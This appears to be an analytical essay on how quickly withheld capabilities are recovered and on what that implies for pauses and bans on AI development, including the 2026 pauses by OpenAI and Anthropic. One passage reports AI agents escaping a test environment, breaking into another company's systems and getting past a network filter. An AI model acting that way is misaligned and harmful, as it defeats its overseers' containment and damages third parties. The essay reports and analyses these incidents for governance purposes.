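The four techniques that returned took four years on average. Counting E as if it had returned after 24 years raises the average to eight, which is still too low because E still hasn't returned.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles this by recording only that E takes more than 24 years. Statisticians call such a case censored. If the return rate is constant, the best estimate is the number of returns divided by all the years of waiting:

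4 / (2 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 24) = 0.1 a year

That gives an average wait of ten years, two and a half times the figure without E.

The Kaplan–Meier method also estimates the delay, but without assuming a constant rate. Each time a technique returns, the method multiplies the share still missing by the fraction of the remaining techniques that did not return then. For the five techniques, the share falls to 80 per cent after two years, 60 after three, 40 after five and 20 after six, and stays there. The method can also use a recent case. If a sixth technique was suppressed four years ago and is still missing, it counts among the remaining techniques at years two and three, then drops out of the calculation. The shares become 83, 67, 44 and 22 per cent.

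Neither method can correct for cases that never got onto the list. Both also assume that the unrecovered cases are otherwise like the rest. If E is still missing because nobody wants it, its absence is little help in estimating how long a wanted technique would take to return.

### Three worked estimates

The estimates below assume that someone starts trying to recover the capability at once. Each range is a rough judgement, meant to contain the true return time about four times in five.

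| Case | What ends the wait | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published software method, code withheld | One of five researchers gets it working | 1 month | 1 week to 1 year |
| Withheld AI model | A rival company has an equal model | 3 months | 1 to 9 months |
| Withheld AI model | Anyone can download an equal model | 7 months | 4 to 15 months |
| Industrial process with no living practitioners | A new batch passes the original tests | 7 years | 4 to 15 years |

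For **a published software method**, the paper shows that the method works and explains most of it, so only the code and some details are missing. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162.

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) worked out dates for 90 of the successes. Half took less than 54 days, but the average was 219 because some took months or years. Raff treated the failures as censored. He had no record of the time spent on them, so he assumed 219 days for each. The main findings held when he used the median instead.

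If the undated successes took about as long as the dated ones, Raff reproduced about 32 per cent of all the papers within 54 days. Five researchers like him would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one success in that time if their failures were independent. But all five may fail if a paper leaves out a vital detail. If every failure were due to the paper, the chance would be 62 per cent. In both cases, the chance of at least one success would reach 50 per cent before day 54, and a month is a reasonable guess.

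Raff worked on and off between 2012 and 2017, before AI models could write much of the code, so a team today would probably be faster. Some of the papers he failed to reproduce may have made false claims, in which case there was no capability to recover. Raff estimates that excellent readability in a paper cut his time by a factor of about 4.5, while low readability made it 3.7 times longer. These estimates are partly circular, because he graded readability by how often he had to reread a paper before he could implement it. A method that needs a large training run would also take longer, since the researchers would have to pay for computing power and wait for the run to finish.

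Suppose a leading company announces a general-purpose AI model and publishes its scores, but withholds the weights and the model's answers. Rivals learn at once that the result is possible, and several are already training similar models, so they are already doing most of the work of finding the method and obtaining the means. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on some tests in 77 days, whereas Graham had forecast at least six months. Three months is therefore a sensible middle estimate for a rival, but the upper estimate should be longer because a model that matches on some tests may not match on all of them.

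The record for downloadable models is longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists 23 open-weight models that each beat all earlier open-weight models on a general index. They came out between 2.2 and 9.8 months after an equally good closed model. In nearly every such comparison, the follower could buy access to the leader's product. Followers of a withheld model might have to wait for a rival to sell something as good before they had useful answers to distil. A three-month wait for the rival, followed by a typical four-month lag, would make the total delay seven months.

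The delay might be shorter than seven months because the two periods would overlap in practice, or longer because open-weight models lag further behind on private tests. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in under five months without clearly matching it. A shared shortage of chips could push the return towards the upper end of the range or beyond it. The list also leaves out delays that had not ended when yaroslavvb compiled it in June, when the best closed model scored 60 and the best open-weight model only 51.

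Suppose a government wants a special material that a closed factory last made thirty years ago, and no one who practiced the process is still alive. Samples and patchy records survive. Only one agency wants the material, so competition won't shorten the wait. Judging by Fogbank and Damascus steel, finding the method might take two to seven years. Building a plant might take another three to six, and getting it to work reliably one to three more.

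If the agency can study the process in a pilot plant during construction, the shortest times give 3 + 1 = 4 years and the longest give 7 + 3 = 10. If it must understand the process before it can design the plant, the range becomes 6 to 16 years. The shortest times are unlikely to all occur together, and so are the longest, so the full range is somewhat too wide for a forecast meant to be right four times in five. But both comparison cases succeeded, and a fair sample would include some that didn't.

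Good management could shorten the delay, since lost knowledge accounted for only part of Fogbank's eight years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an official finding that the delays might not have happened if the agency had carried out its own risk management plan.

### Can a trend line replace the procedure?

Where many return times are available, a forecaster can skip these steps and simply extend the trend. Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did this for the open-weight lag in *Prediction* on 22 June, using the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag on that index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026.

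The lag did not reach zero. Raschka measured it at 93 days for that day, using a different index from the same company. On the index Dborin had used, EconoTimes put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on 4 December.

The prediction had looked much better six weeks earlier. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October that the new model scored 55 on the index and the leader scored 58. By December the same model scored only 46 or 47, apparently because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, so the gaps in points are not directly comparable. Stronger closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, had also come out between those dates.

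Dborin had given good reasons for doubt in the same article. He repeated the exercise on all 18 measures available from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed almost constant at just under five months. On the company's coding index the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the others it had grown moderately. He concluded that, depending on the measure, one could predict either parity by Christmas or a continuing lag of five months, perhaps growing.

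The fitted date also depended on which points the line was fitted to. On the same index, yaroslavvb's figures show the lag peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024 and standing at 3.4 months in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in March 2027, almost four months after Dborin's date. By the time Dborin published, the lag had already risen from its low of 2.2 months. Scores for early models add noise because the index uses tests far too hard for them. Cloutier and colleagues avoid a single fixed set of tests for this reason.

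A straight line also leaves out the reason for the lag. Followers need time to train a model after they learn what the leader has done, so the lag is unlikely to fall smoothly to zero unless they make the same advances themselves. Dborin's line, extended a few more months, would have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones. Assuming in June that the lag would stay at 3.4 months would have given an estimate close to the three months that Raschka measured.

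## What do these delays imply for a pause or ban on AI development?

If followers are three months behind, a leading company that pauses alone has roughly three months before somebody overtakes it. This lag is a poor guide to a pause that rivals join, because researchers measured it while the leaders kept advancing and selling their products.

A pause leaves the next capability unbuilt, whereas deletion and unlearning remove existing ones. The effect of a pause therefore depends on who still has the computing power, data, code, skilled people and methods to build that next capability.

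### Four policies

| Policy | What stops | What carries on | Who could still build the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | New weights at that company | All work elsewhere, and often the company's own research | Every rival |
| All leading companies pause | New leading models, and so new scores and answers to learn from | Sales of existing models, chip production, followers' work | Companies outside the agreement |
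| A ban on large training runs | Legal use of enough computing power for a big run | Research on algorithms, small runs, fine-tuning | Anyone who can get the same result with less computing power, and countries outside the ban |
| A ban that also covers research on algorithms | Open progress in methods and, in time, the skill that practice keeps up | Use of existing weights and published papers | People working in secret, and countries outside the ban |

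A company that pauses alone can delay the next capability by the length of its pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. If it is two months ahead and pauses for six, a rival reaches that capability about two months later than the company would have. If it isn't ahead, its pause causes little delay.

Suppose instead that all the leading American companies stop for a year while Chinese companies continue from seven months behind, the average gap according to Epoch AI. If the Chinese companies kept up their pace, they would catch up after seven months and finish the year five months ahead. Their lead might be smaller, though, because the seven-month gap is for companies with a leader to learn from, and they would have none after catching up.

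The Chinese companies would also have less computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one overall and 3.5 to one between leading laboratories. The 3.5-to-one advantage might make research at an American laboratory 1.9 times as fast as at a Chinese one when both have equally good models. At that rate, the Chinese companies would make only about 2.6 months' worth of American progress in the last five months of the year. The 1.9 figure is a rough guess, and no Chinese company has yet led the field long enough to test it.

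*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leader's pause can also slow its followers, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and weights to steal. This effect would start late, because the leaders' existing models would presumably stay on sale and followers could learn from them until they caught up. The effect would also be smaller for a company like Z.ai, if Interconnects is right that such a company depends more on practice problems than on distillation.

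A short lag is also weak evidence about whether an agreement would hold, because followers who are able to catch up may choose not to. Biologists could have kept combining genes after the 1974 letter, but they stopped. The lag matters more for the terms of the agreement, which would have to cover followers as well as leaders. Members would also need to detect cheating quickly, since a company that broke the agreement could get ahead within months.

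In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately slowing AI development without necessarily stopping it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports collective action by the companies, with help from governments.

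### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped first. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), it paused its most advanced training on 18 August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. During a security test, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest risk level for hacking in OpenAI's safety rules.

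The improved security failed on 20 September, when an agent in a supposedly closed environment found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

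Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining (the first long round of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

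The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about the size of the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a possibility that outsiders can't easily check: the company may have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to use the time and chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

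Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the field, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of what such measures would achieve if companies kept to them as AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
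|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one company's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| A 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable | Very rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

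The two figures for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep using the last model to finish its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The delay still exceeds 60 days, presumably because the wait applies to every new model. The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and assumes a start in January 2027.

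All these figures rest on the assumptions of one group, which wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, and nobody has yet been able to check them against events. The order of the estimates is more believable than their size. Larsen and Dean argue that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or labour, or makes companies use it less efficiently. Postponing one training run while research continues does little of either. By this reasoning, OpenAI's 11-day stop in September may have set back progress more than Anthropic's six weeks did, because it halted evaluation as well as training and ended with a discarded run. Parrack thinks that pauses, failed runs and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in all, and that a company that moved more slowly might avoid such setbacks and lose no time overall.

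### A bill and a chip rule

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This narrower ban is closer to a ban on research than to a limit on training runs.

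An American law would leave foreign companies free to continue unless it also restricted their supplies. Another Sanders bill, a moratorium on new data centres, would stop the United States from exporting advanced AI chips to any country without comparable laws, according to a summary quoted in a comment on *contra leicht on ai pauses*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November already restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to run chips they could not import. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business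 Times, November 2026) say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would add about three months to its average lag, rather than double it, if each new model were as close to the leaders on release day as before. New models would probably be further behind, because Moonshot would also have less computing power for experiments. The forecast is second-hand and describes a complete loss of access, which a licensing rule may not cause. If the forecast is right, chip controls would give American companies more time to pause than the present lag suggests.

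### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

One objection to a temporary pause is that chips would keep improving while it lasted. When it ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities might jump to where they would have been without the pause. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. A jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because safety researchers and the public would have little time to adjust to each new level.

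AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where steady improvement paused for an outside reason, then caught up rapidly because inputs had improved. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress almost stopped from 1939 to 1963, at first because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite regain the old trend and then stalled again.

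Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but a technical difficulty in the cables caused that pause. After America lifted its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or slower.

The paper offers three explanations. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. Recombinant DNA research, for example, resumed under stricter rules than before. Second, investors and students move to other fields during a ban. Third, an input such as chips may stop improving when its biggest customer stops buying, which matters for AI because AI developers buy so many of them.

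The search is stronger evidence that the conditions for an overhang are rare than that a jump wouldn't happen if they were met. The record did jump in the one case that met them. AI Impacts also investigated the cause of a pause only where growth sped up afterwards, so inputs may also have failed to improve during some of the many pauses that ended in slow growth.

Whether the explanation about chip sales holds depends on the kind of pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power for serving customers. Demand for chips would then stay high, and companies could switch those chips back to training as soon as the pause ended. A cap has the same drawback. In an example from Larsen and Dean, research to make AI more capable falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, so lifting the cap could more than triple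 that share immediately.

Better algorithms could cause a bigger jump than better chips. At the 49 per cent annual improvement that Epoch AI reports, the same budget would buy 2.2 times as much chip performance after two years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the computing power needed for a given result would fall a hundredfold over the same period. That guess is very uncertain, and progress would slow if researchers couldn't try their ideas in large runs. Still, a ban on large training runs would probably store up the most progress if it left research alone and the least if it covered research too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this "algorithmic overhang" as a reason to delay the use of new models but not their training.

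Other critics think now is the wrong time for a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop AI development and resume later from a worse position, and prefers letting governments adjust its speed. According to a reply, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, he considers present conditions unusually good because there is little unused computing power, several companies compete, and democracies control the supply of chips. The reply objects that he treats the future after a pause as a new random draw from a fixed set of possibilities. The objection has some force, because governments could use a pause to change those conditions, for instance by tightening export controls.

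Even if AI development later caught up completely, a pause would still have gained some time. Capabilities due during the pause would arrive late, and only those due after the catch-up would arrive on their original dates.

### How much surveillance would a ban need?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that an indefinite pause would probably fail in the long run without a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose, another researcher, fears that a world government strong enough to enforce such a pause could become a permanent tyranny. They worry that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on an ordinary computer.

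The worry that a pause would require a police state seems exaggerated for a short pause. A pause would bind only the very few organisations with huge numbers of chips, as noted in a reply to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an argument that pauses do not last and create harmful incentives. American safety rules made nuclear power stations so expensive that companies nearly stopped building them for decades, without turning the country into a police state. Like power stations, large data centres are costly and hard to hide. Barnett himself thought that ordinary institutions might manage a pause of 50 years, though not one of 1,000.

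Inspectors would still need extensive access to the companies. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log what all its chips do, sort the work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and let an independent auditor check the result. They admit they can't define the first category precisely, and Leicht thinks limits of this kind would be easy to game. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, identifies unmonitored chips as the basic weakness, since a company could do the forbidden work on them. This monitoring would be intrusive for a few dozen firms at most, but it wouldn't involve watching the public.

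The police-state objection grows stronger as the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 times as much computing power as the law allows. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, people could train the model legally after two years. At the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, they could do so after about five. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more organisations. Or they could restrict research on algorithms, which would mean monitoring people instead of buildings. A new algorithm, like a new cipher, may fit on a few pages, and its inventor could keep it secret. Regulators would therefore face a harder choice under a long ban than under a short one, and the objection applies mainly to long bans.

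### Are a few months worth having?

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to do so, and that "even an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Gould and Bostock estimate that the shorter of the waiting periods he has since proposed would provide about four months.

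Critics of Anthropic want far more than the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

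If Christiano is right about the timing, a two-month delay would be a large part of the time left, but it would help only with work that can be finished in that time. Some useful work can be done in months. Anthropic's partners, for example, repaired a great deal of software in the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Companies could also use a delay to protect their weights, which Parrack considers essential because a rival that steals a model eliminates the lead at once. Nobody knows how long it would take to learn to align much more capable systems, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about the value of a short pause largely because they expect that work to take very different amounts of time.
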